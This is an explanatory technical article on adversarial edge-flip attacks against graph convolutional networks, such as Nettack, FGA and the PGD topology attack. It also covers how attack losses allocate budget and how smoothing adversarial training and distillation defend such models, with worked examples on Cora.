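# Adversarial Training as a Defence for Graph Neural Networks: Smoothing Adversarial Training and the Limits of Scale

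## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm alters the model's inputs to cause errors, and the model learns to give the right answer despite the changes. The method comes from image classification. Around 2018, researchers began applying it to graph neural networks (GNNs), which work on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. A GNN computes its output for each item from the features of that item and of the items linked to it, so an attacker can change the output for an item by adding or removing a few links, without altering the item itself.

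In *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed one of the first defences against such attacks. The method, which became known as smoothing adversarial training, combines training on a perturbed network with softened labels. One of their test networks has 2,708 nodes, but social networks and web graphs have millions, and straightforward training against link changes is too computationally demanding at that size.

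### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table in which $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds the node features, one row of numbers per node. Node classification means predicting a label for every node when only a few nodes are labelled.

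The usual test case is Cora, a citation network. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, describe it as 2,708 papers with 5,429 citation links, which they treat as undirected. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. Training uses the features and links of every paper, but only 20 labels per class (140 in all, or about 5% of the papers).

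The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is also the one that Chen, Wu and colleagues set out to defend. In its two-layer form it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

The innermost product, $XW^{(0)}$, turns each node's raw features into a shorter list of hidden features, where $W^{(0)}$ is a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the second layer, another weight matrix, $W^{(1)}$, turns the hidden features into one score per class, and $\hat{A}$ mixes those scores among neighbours. Softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and row $i$ of $Z$ holds the probabilities for node $i$. Because the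 mixing happens twice, a node's prediction depends on everything up to two links away.

The matrix $\hat{A}$ encodes the graph. Kipf and Welling first link every node to itself, giving $\tilde{A} = A + I$, so that a node's own features are included in its sum. They then divide each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees, where the degree $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of links of node $i$, including the self-link. The entry for two linked nodes is therefore $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. A closely related formula without this normalisation can make the numbers grow at every layer until training becomes unstable. Most entries of $\hat{A}$ are zero, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

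Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each labelled node is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Using the links between nodes greatly improves accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary two-layer network, which processes each node separately. Attackers exploit this dependence on links.

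Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there is one layer, that it takes a plain average, and that a positive average means class 1 and a negative one class 2. A node and its two neighbours each score $+1$. The average is 1, so the node falls in class 1. Now somebody adds one edge, to a node that scores $-4$. The average becomes

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 4}{4} = -0.25,$$

and the prediction flips, although nobody has changed the node's features or those of anything near it. Removing edges would not have worked here, since the average stays at 1 whichever neighbour goes.

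A node with nine neighbours, all at $+1$, is harder to move. One edge to a $-4$ node lowers its average to about 0.55, a second lowers it to about 0.17, and a third takes it below zero. In a real GCN, the new neighbour's degree also matters. If the target has degree 4 after the attack and the new neighbour has degree 100, the neighbour's score has weight $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, compared with 0.25 in the plain average. Other things being equal, an attacker therefore does better to link the target to a node with few links.

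### What an attacker may change

An edge flip is one change by the attacker: adding an absent edge or removing an existing one. The budget is the number of flips the attacker may make. If $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, a budget of $\Delta$ means

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

The condition $u<v$ makes the sum count each pair once. A budget may apply to the whole graph or to one node. If only the whole graph has a budget, the attacker can use all of it to rewire a few neighbourhoods. Some attacks also change node features, which counts against the same budget, but work on adversarial training for GNNs has mostly dealt with edges. This focus is plausible because, for example, fraudsters in a credit-scoring system can fake connections to customers with high credit (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*).

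A local attack targets one node's prediction, while a global attack targets the predictions of many nodes under one shared budget. Much of the literature uses "targeted" and "untargeted" for roughly the same distinction. A local attack does not have to change any of its target's edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) distinguish a direct attack, which manipulates the target node itself, from an influencer attack, which works only through other nodes. Influencer attacks are possible because a GCN has two layers, so flipping an edge at a neighbour changes what that neighbour passes on to the target.

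Attacks also differ in their timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has trained on the clean version, so the weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate what weights the model will learn from the altered graph.

The distinction between evasion and poisoning is clear for images, but for graphs it depends on when the model first sees the test nodes. In the transductive setting, which is standard for Cora, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels. In the inductive setting, the model sees them only after training. Zügner and colleagues point out that test nodes in the transductive setting are themselves training data, so attacking them before training is a form of poisoning. They consider evasion unrealistic in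 this setting because in practice somebody would retrain the model on the manipulated graph. The transductive setting also distorts tests of defences. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model that has seen the clean test nodes can memorise the answers.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, and so trains a substitute model and attacks that instead. The flips that work on the substitute often work on the real model too.

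Three attacks recur in the work on smoothing adversarial training and its successors. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, is a local attack that scores candidate changes on a simplified, linear GCN and makes the most damaging one at each step, while keeping the graph's degree distribution close to the original. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the fast gradient attack (FGA), also local, in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*. It computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to each entry of $A$, then at each step flips the pair of nodes with the largest gradient, skipping pairs where the gradient calls for adding an edge that already exists. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on graphs, which is global, in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. It represents every possible flip as a number between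 0 and 1, adjusts all the numbers together along the gradient, and brings them back within the budget after each step. At the end, it draws whole flips at random, using the numbers as probabilities.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran these attacks under equal conditions, with PGD also aimed at single nodes. On Cora, they took 50 test nodes at a time that a GCN classified correctly and allowed the attacker one flip per node. As evasion attacks, Nettack changed the prediction for 29.6% of the nodes, PGD for 29.3% and FGA for 27.9%. All three were slightly more effective as poisoning attacks, at 30.0% to 33.5%. A crude baseline that picks nodes by degree and features, without gradients, changed 13.2% of predictions in the evasion setting.

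These are shares of 50 target nodes, not of all the nodes in Cora. Ngo and colleagues chose ten targets for having the smallest margin between the right class and the runner-up, ten for the largest margin, ten each for the highest and lowest degree, and the rest at random. Earlier studies had mostly left out high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so made attacks look stronger than they are. Even on this more balanced selection, a single change makes an undefended GCN misclassify more than a quarter of the targets.

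### Training against the worst allowed graph

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Write $\theta$ for all the weights, $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i$ for the prediction for node $i$ on a graph $\tilde{G}$, $y_i$ for the node's label and $\ell$ for the loss. Let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of all graphs that the attacker can make from the clean graph $G$ within the budget. With $m$ labelled nodes, the objective, as Gosch and colleagues state it, is

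$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximization fixes the weights and searches for the allowed graph with the highest loss. The outer minimization then fixes that graph and updates the weights to lower the loss on it. The new weights have new weak points, so the attack has to run again before the next update.

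In the averaging example, the inner step would find the edge to the $-4$ node. The outer step might then shrink the weight on whatever feature produced that score. If the score moves to $-2$, the average after the attack is $(3-2)/4 = +0.25$ and the node stays in class 1. The drawback is that if the $-4$ node does belong to class 2, the model now classifies it with lower confidence.

If the inner maximum is low for a labelled node, the loss on that node is low for every allowed graph. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum, but in practice the inner step is an attack algorithm that finds a bad graph, which may be far from the worst one. A low training loss then shows only that the model withstands the attack it was trained on. The worst graph is especially hard to find because each edge is either present or absent, so the attacker has to search among combinations of edge flips.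 In 2019, Xu and colleagues used their PGD attack for the inner step, in what they describe as the first optimisation-based adversarial training of GNNs.

The min-max form itself comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for images. There the attacker adds a small perturbation to an image $x$, and in the standard test no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its full range. The inner step is PGD in its original form. It starts from a random point within the limit, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has gone too far, and repeats:

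$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\Pi$ does the clipping and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer step is ordinary training on the images that result. Mądry and colleagues had a reason to trust this inner step. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, it ended at many different perturbations but at almost the same loss, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not find anything much worse.

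The results have held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. It later scored 44.04% under attack and 87.14% on clean images on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every model. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard scored 0.00% under attack and 94.78% on clean images. By 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. Robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

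Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as a normal one. That figure is for images, where the attacker can adjust only the pixels of one picture at a time, each by a small amount.

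## How attacking a graph differs from attacking an image

In adversarial training on images, the inner step changes every pixel in small increments. This does not work on a graph, because an attacker cannot change an edge by a small amount. Two more difficulties, according to Jin and colleagues, are that nodes are not independent of one another and that it is hard to measure whether a change to a graph is noticeable.

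### Edges are either present or absent

Suppose two papers in Cora have no citation between them, so that $A_{ij} = 0$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that entry is positive. An image attack would add a small amount, say 0.01. But a citation is either present or absent, so the attacker can only change the entry to 1. The gradient describes the loss near 0 and may be badly wrong about the effect of adding a whole edge.

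The attacker also cannot try every combination of edge flips. Cora's nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips, and a typical budget of 5% of the edges allows 271 flips.

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues judged gradient-based methods unsuited to graphs for this reason, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) warned that such methods might be invalid there. Attackers have still found two ways to use gradients. Greedy attacks such as FGA use them only to rank possible flips, while the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues lets edges take fractional values during the search.

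### One graph and one budget for all nodes

With images, the inner step splits into separate problems. Each picture $x_i$ has its own perturbation $\delta_i$ and its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the total loss by maximising the loss on each picture in turn. A graph allows no such split, because every prediction comes from the same altered graph. If $\ell_i(\tilde{G})$ is the loss of node $i$ on the graph $\tilde{G}$, then

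$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde{G}) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \ell_i(\tilde{G}).$$

The right-hand side describes an attacker who can use a different graph against every node. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Collective Robustness Certificates* why a real attacker, who must use one graph for all nodes, misleads fewer of them. Misleading some nodes may require adding an edge that must be absent for the attack on other nodes to work. Even when the flips do not conflict, making all of them may exceed the budget.

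A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a prediction. Earlier certificates treated each node separately, as if the attacker could change the graph differently for each one. Schuchardt and colleagues required a single altered graph for all nodes and used the fact that a change affects only nearby nodes. This raised the average number of changes they could certify on the citation network Citeseer from 7 to 351. Those were changes to node features, so the figures do not carry over directly to edges.

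In a two-layer GCN, a flip between $u$ and $v$ can change the prediction for any node within two links of either, but not for nodes further away. Part of the effect comes from the normalisation, because a new edge raises the degrees of $u$ and $v$, which lowers the weight on all their other links. In the inner step, the attacker therefore has to choose which neighbourhoods to attack, and a flip that harms the predictions for several nodes is worth more than one that harms a single prediction. In any one round of training, the model is trained on unaltered neighbourhoods for labelled nodes out of reach of the chosen flips, whereas in adversarial training on images the attacker can perturb every picture in the batch.

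Before running their experiments, Zügner and colleagues thought this dependence might make a prediction harder to change, because it rests on many nodes, or might allow one manipulated node to change the predictions for others.

### Whether the right label is still right

Within the usual pixel limit, an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and anyone can check this by looking. Zügner and colleagues argue that this check is not available for graphs because the changes cannot be made arbitrarily small and people cannot usefully inspect a large graph by eye. Nettack instead uses a statistical test on the degree distribution. But in a citation graph, an attacker could replace all of a paper's citations in one field with citations in another without changing that distribution much.

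The inner step of adversarial training searches the whole set $\mathcal{B}(G)$. If that set includes graphs on which a node's true class has changed, the search may well find them, and the outer step then trains the model to predict the old label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses synthetic graphs to measure how often standard budgets allow such changes, and calls it over-robustness when a model keeps its prediction after the true class has changed.

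### The PGD topology attack

Xu and colleagues give each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. The altered graph is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + C_{ij}\, s_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is $+1$ if the edge is absent and $-1$ if it is present. Additions and removals thus become the same kind of variable, and the budget is simply $\sum s_{ij} \le \Delta$.

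The attack first relaxes the problem by letting each $s_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 turns an absent edge into an edge of weight 0.3, and cuts an existing edge to weight 0.7. The GCN can process such a graph, since its formula only multiplies and adds the entries of the matrix. The loss $L$ now has a usable gradient with respect to every $s_{ij}$, and the attack takes a step of size $\eta$ along it:

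$$a = s + \eta\, \nabla L(s).$$

The result usually breaks the budget, and some values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The projection replaces $a$ with the nearest point that obeys both limits. If clipping each value to the range is enough to meet the budget, nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the attack subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every value before clipping,

$$s_{ij} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, a_{ij} - \mu)\big),$$

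and chooses $\mu$ so that the total is exactly $\Delta$. It finds $\mu$ by bisection: if the total is too high, $\mu$ must be larger, and if it is too low, smaller. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds of gradient step and projection to test the convergence of the attack.

At the end, the attack treats each $s_{ij}$ as the probability of a flip and draws 20 random graphs made of whole edges. It discards those that exceed the budget and, in the experiments, keeps the one on which the model makes the most errors.

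A four-node graph shows the steps, again using the one-layer averaging model, in which a positive average means class 1. Nodes 1 and 2 score 2, node 3 scores 4, and node 4 scores $-5$. Edges link node 1 to nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 has no links. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to class 1. Their averages are 2.67, 2 and 3, so the model classifies all three correctly. The attacker wants the model to misclassify at least one of them and may make one flip. The loss is minus the sum of their averages.

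| Pair | Edge now? | Gradient | After a step of 0.2 | After projection | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | no | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 2–4 | no | 3.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 1–4 | no | 2.56 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1–3 | yes | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | yes | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | no | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The first gradient comes from node 3. A weak link to node 4 pulls node 3's average from 3 towards $-5$, at a rate of $(-5-3)/2 = -4$, so the loss rises at a rate of 4. After the step, the positive values add up to 2.01, about twice the budget of 1. Subtracting $\mu = 0.337$ from each value and setting any negative results to zero brings the total to 1. After further rounds, the values settle at 0.55, 0.39 and 0.06.

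The attack now draws whole flips. About a quarter of the draws contain two or more flips and exceed the budget, and about another quarter contain none. Roughly one draw in six consists of the flip 2–4 alone, so that flip is almost certain to turn up in 20 draws. It is the only single flip that causes an error, because a full edge to node 4 changes node 2's average to $(2+2-5)/3 = -0.33$. The same edge from node 3 gives $(4+2-5)/3 = +0.33$, and from node 1 it gives $+0.75$, both still positive. A greedy attack that followed the largest gradient would have used its only flip to add 3–4, which causes no error.

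Measured by the sum of the three averages, the relaxed graph is also more damaging than any graph the attacker could build. Its fractional edges lower the sum to 4.65, while the best single flip lowers it only to 5. Yet all three averages are still positive on the relaxed graph, so there is no error. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) recommends monitoring the difference between the relaxed solution and the final one.

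On Cora, with a budget of 5% of the edges, the PGD attack raised the share of test nodes that a GCN misclassified from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack on the same fixed model reached 25.2%. DICE, which removes links within classes and adds links between them without using gradients, reached 18.9%. PGD's joint search keeps a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

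### The attack inside a training loop

Xu and colleagues then alternated this attack with ordinary weight updates. Each round starts from the previous round's flip values. With the weights fixed, the algorithm takes 20 gradient steps to raise the loss, each followed by a projection. It then fixes the flip values and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph. Training ran for 1,000 rounds, or about 21,000 gradient computations, compared with 200 for normal training. Xu and colleagues also doubled the number of hidden features from 16 to 32, following Mądry and colleagues, to give the model enough capacity for the harder task. On Cora, misclassification under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0%, although Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the gain to self-training.

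The training loop omits the last step of the attack, in which whole flips are drawn, so the model trains on a graph with fractional edges. In the four-node example, this graph would give three correctly classified nodes and a moderately high loss, though one real edge is enough to cause an error. Training on the relaxed graph may still help, since lowering the loss there also raises the averages that a real attack would target. But it is not quite the min-max problem that the method is meant to solve.

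Xu and colleagues also show how this problem relates to poisoning. With $L(s, \theta)$ for the loss under flips $s$ and weights $\theta$,

$$\max_{s} \min_{\theta} L(s, \theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} \max_{s} L(s, \theta).$$

On the left, the attacker alters the graph first and the model then trains on the result, as in poisoning. On the right, the model is trained first and the attacker then alters the graph, as in evasion. Each side does at least as well going second as going first. If both sides find their true optimum, a model that has to withstand every allowed graph with one set of weights therefore cannot have a lower worst-case loss than a model that retrains after each attack.

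### Which nodes to spend the budget on

Xu and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for the attack in their training loop, as Mądry and colleagues had done for images. This does little harm with images, because raising the loss further on a picture that the model already gets wrong doesn't weaken the attack on any other picture. On a graph, though, every flip used on a node that the model already misclassifies is one that the attacker cannot use elsewhere.

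Cross-entropy encourages exactly this waste. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace the problem to the logarithm. If $p$ is the probability of a node's right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the graph is

$$\nabla_A(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_A\, p.$$

The factor $1/p$ is 10 for a node at 0.1 and 2.5 for a node at 0.4. In their two-class illustration, removing an edge between two nodes lowers one from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the other at 0.6. The first node is already misclassified, so the next flip should target the second. But the factor is 5 for the first node and 1.67 for the second, so the attack is likely to keep targeting the first.

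Some of this imbalance cancels out, because $p$ changes slowly when it is close to 0. The rest is easier to see in terms of the margin $m$, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other class score, both before softmax. A negative margin means an error. The table gives the slope of several attack losses for a two-class model, which is how much the attacker gains by lowering a node's margin slightly.

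| Attack loss | Clearly wrong ($m=-3$) | Just wrong ($m=-0.5$) | Just right ($m=0.5$) | Clearly right ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that are already clearly misclassified. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 nodes, Geisler and colleagues found that an attack with a budget of 1% of the edges used much of it on such nodes. In some runs on a one-layer GCN, accuracy dropped at first and then recovered almost to its clean level while the cross-entropy loss kept rising, so the loss was a misleading measure of the attack's success.

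To lower accuracy with few edge flips, an attacker should ignore misclassified nodes and start with the correctly classified nodes closest to the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues prove that this order is optimal under two simplifying assumptions: the attacked nodes' neighbourhoods do not overlap, and the number of flips a node requires depends only on its margin. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, ignores misclassified nodes but weights all correctly classified ones equally. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any predictions.

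Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. It worked very well in a greedy attack but hardly improved PGD because of the projection step. Once a node is misclassified, its loss no longer contributes to the gradient, so nothing raises the values of the flips that caused the error, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from every value in each round. The values of those flips shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the attack has to start over on it.

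Geisler's group therefore proposed the tanh margin, which the attacker maximises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ before softmax and $c^*$ is the right class. The loss is steepest at the boundary and flattens out on both sides. It still rewards the attacker for pushing a node a little past the boundary, which prevents the oscillation, but offers almost nothing for pushing it further.

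Liu and colleagues get nearly the same loss by dropping the logarithm and having the attacker minimise $p$ itself. In a two-class model, $p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(m/2)\big)$, so this is the tanh margin with a gentler slope.

The choice of loss makes a considerable difference. On Cora ML, a citation network of about 2,800 nodes, a GCN classified 82.7% of test nodes correctly before any attack. Geisler and colleagues attacked it with PGD under both losses:

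| Budget (share of edges) | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, tanh margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 66.2% |

The tanh margin lowered the model's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.2 at the smallest budget, and by 16.5 instead of 10.7 at the largest. The choice of loss function mattered more here than the search method. A greedy attack with masked cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 64.1% at a budget of 10%, slightly lower than PGD did with the tanh margin.

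The advantage did not hold for every model. PGD with cross-entropy was slightly stronger against a GNN that replaces the usual weighted sum with a kind of median, leaving 74.5% accuracy at a budget of 10%, compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin. Geisler and colleagues computed these flips on an undefended GCN and applied them to the defended model, so the ranking might change if the attack targeted the defended model directly.

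If the attack loss is weak, the model trains on graphs that are much less damaging than the worst ones. Gosch and colleagues therefore use the tanh margin as the attack loss in their own adversarial training. After the first ten iterations, they run a new attack on the current model at every iteration.

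## How smoothing adversarial training works

Smoothing adversarial training runs the attack against a trained GCN, collects the edge flips into one altered graph, and trains a new GCN on that graph with softened labels, without repeating the attack during training. Chen and colleagues described the method in their 2019 preprint, and the name comes from the journal version, *Smoothing Adversarial Training for GNN* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

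The preprint describes four defences that can each be used alone. Global adversarial training and target-label adversarial training alter the graph. Smoothing distillation and the smoothing cross-entropy loss soften the labels without changing the graph. Chen and colleagues also test Ensemble, which combines global adversarial training with both kinds of smoothing. The later name, smoothing adversarial training, fits this combination best.

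The abbreviation SAT is ambiguous, because Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) use it for a different method in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*. "Smoothing" is ambiguous too. Gosch and colleagues obtain certificates for their models with randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes the majority vote. In *Graph Adversarial Training* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2019), smoothness means that linked nodes should get similar predictions. Chen and colleagues use "smoothing" to mean softening the training labels, in the hope that the model's output will then change less steeply when somebody changes an edge.

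### One flip for each labelled node

Global adversarial training has four steps:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph $A$.
2. For each labelled node in turn, run a local attack on that GCN and record the one flip that the attack chooses.
3. Apply all the recorded flips to $A$.
4. Train a new GCN on the altered graph, with the original labels.

If the attack on the $t$-th labelled node chooses the pair $(i,j)$, the update is

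$$\hat{A}^{t}_{ij} = \hat{A}^{t-1}_{ij} + c_{ij}, \qquad \hat{A}^0 = A,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is $+1$ to add an edge, $-1$ to remove one and 0 to leave the pair alone. After the last of the $m$ labelled nodes, $\hat{A}^m$ is the graph for the second round of training.

Chen and colleagues do not specify which attack they use to choose the flips. Nettack and their own FGA are obvious candidates, since they use both in their experiments.

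The second GCN should learn to classify each labelled node correctly despite one misleading edge. In a GCN, node degrees alone determine how much each neighbour counts, so the model cannot learn to ignore that edge. It can only learn to rely less on the features through which the new neighbour misleads it. All nodes share the same weights, so this change also applies to test nodes, for which no edges were flipped. Whether it protects them depends on how closely a real attacker's edges resemble those used in training.

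The attack in step 2 always receives the clean graph. When FGA makes several flips, it normally recomputes the gradient after each one, as in the original paper by Chen and colleagues, so that the next flip takes account of earlier changes. Global adversarial training instead chooses the best flip for each node as if nothing else changes, even though it applies all the flips to the same graph.

Suppose attacks on 20 labelled nodes each add a link to the same node $w$, which has degree 2 including its self-link. If each target has degree 4 after the attack, a single new link raises the degree of $w$ to 3 and gives the score of $w$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} = 0.29$. With all 20 links, $w$ has degree 22 and the weight falls to $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 22} = 0.11$. The second GCN then trains against links with well under half the strength on which each attack was based.

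The formula also has a small gap when two labelled nodes from different classes are each other's best new neighbour. Adding 1 for each node then produces an entry of 2, which is not a valid edge. A program would presumably cap the entry at 1, leaving fewer flips than labelled nodes.

The number of labelled nodes therefore sets the maximum number of flips, however many links the graph has. The preprint uses 267 labelled nodes on Cora, almost twice the 140 of Kipf and Welling, and its three networks end up with very different amounts of perturbation:

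| Network | Links | Labelled nodes (maximum flips) | Flips as a share of links | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol.Blogs (political blogs) | 19,090 | 121 | 0.6% | 25.6 |
| Cora | 5,429 | 267 | 4.9% | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 4,732 | 330 | 7.0% | 2.9 |

On Cora the maximum is close to the 5% budget that Xu and colleagues used. On Pol.Blogs the second GCN trains on an almost unchanged graph, and one flip changes a much smaller share of a typical node's neighbourhood.

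### How it differs from the min-max loop

In the min-max loop, the altered graph changes along with the weights. Here it is a fixed graph, $\hat{G}$, and the second round of training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})_i, y_i\big),$$

which is ordinary training on an unusual graph. The second GCN has different weights, and therefore different weak points, and nothing in the procedure looks for them.

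Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under attack. That would be true if training used the worst allowed graph. But $\hat{G}$ is just one graph, chosen to mislead a different model. For any weights $\theta$, and a budget of $m$ flips,

$$\sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})_i, y_i\big) \;\le\; \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big),$$

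so the training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The second GCN is much like the victim model in a grey-box poisoning attack, except that the defender chose the flips and aimed them at nodes whose correct labels are available in training.

The shortcut saves computation because it takes one attack per labelled node and two ordinary training runs, whereas Xu and colleagues computed about 21,000 gradients. It also demands more of the model than the older method of Dai and colleagues, which the preprint uses as a baseline. That method deletes edges at random at each training step, so the model never trains on added edges or on deletions chosen to do harm.

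### Training to protect one class

Target-label adversarial training uses the same steps but attacks only the labelled nodes of one class. On Cora, which has seven classes, this takes about 38 flips on average, or 0.7% of the number of links. The method is intended for cases where the defender knows which nodes an attacker will want to hide, such as the members of a criminal group in a social network.

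"Global" means that the training covers labelled nodes of every class, not that it uses a global attack. Both kinds of training use local attacks, one for each node they cover.

Restricting the flips to one class biases the model towards that class. During training, nodes of the protected class keep their labels but have misleading neighbours, while nodes of other classes mostly keep clean neighbourhoods. The model can fit this data most easily by predicting the protected class more readily. An attacker then finds it harder to get nodes of that class misclassified, but nodes of other classes are more likely to be mistaken for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decision boundary moves to protect the chosen class at the expense of the others.

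### Smoothing distillation

Chen and colleagues believe that retraining alone is not enough. They cite work on images which found that a clever enough attacker can always find new adversarial examples, no matter how the decision boundary moves. Their two smoothing methods are meant to make the model less sensitive in general.

Smoothing distillation comes from a method for shrinking models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one. These probabilities contain information that a plain label lacks. In their example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

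To make such small probabilities count, Hinton and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

For scores of 6, 2 and 1, the usual temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. A temperature of 10, which Chen and colleagues use, gives 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. The order is the same, but the probabilities are much closer together.

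Smoothing distillation first trains a GCN at temperature $T$ on the ordinary (hard) labels. It then records this GCN's output probabilities as soft labels, for the labelled nodes only. Finally, it trains a second GCN of the same size on both the hard and soft labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 for prediction. This differs from self-training, in which a first model supplies labels for the unlabelled nodes.

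Distilling a network into another with the same architecture does not make the model smaller. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) had already used this technique, called defensive distillation, to protect image classifiers. On handwritten digits, it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, although later attacks bypassed it. The main difference from smoothing adversarial training is that defensive distillation trains its second network on the soft labels alone.

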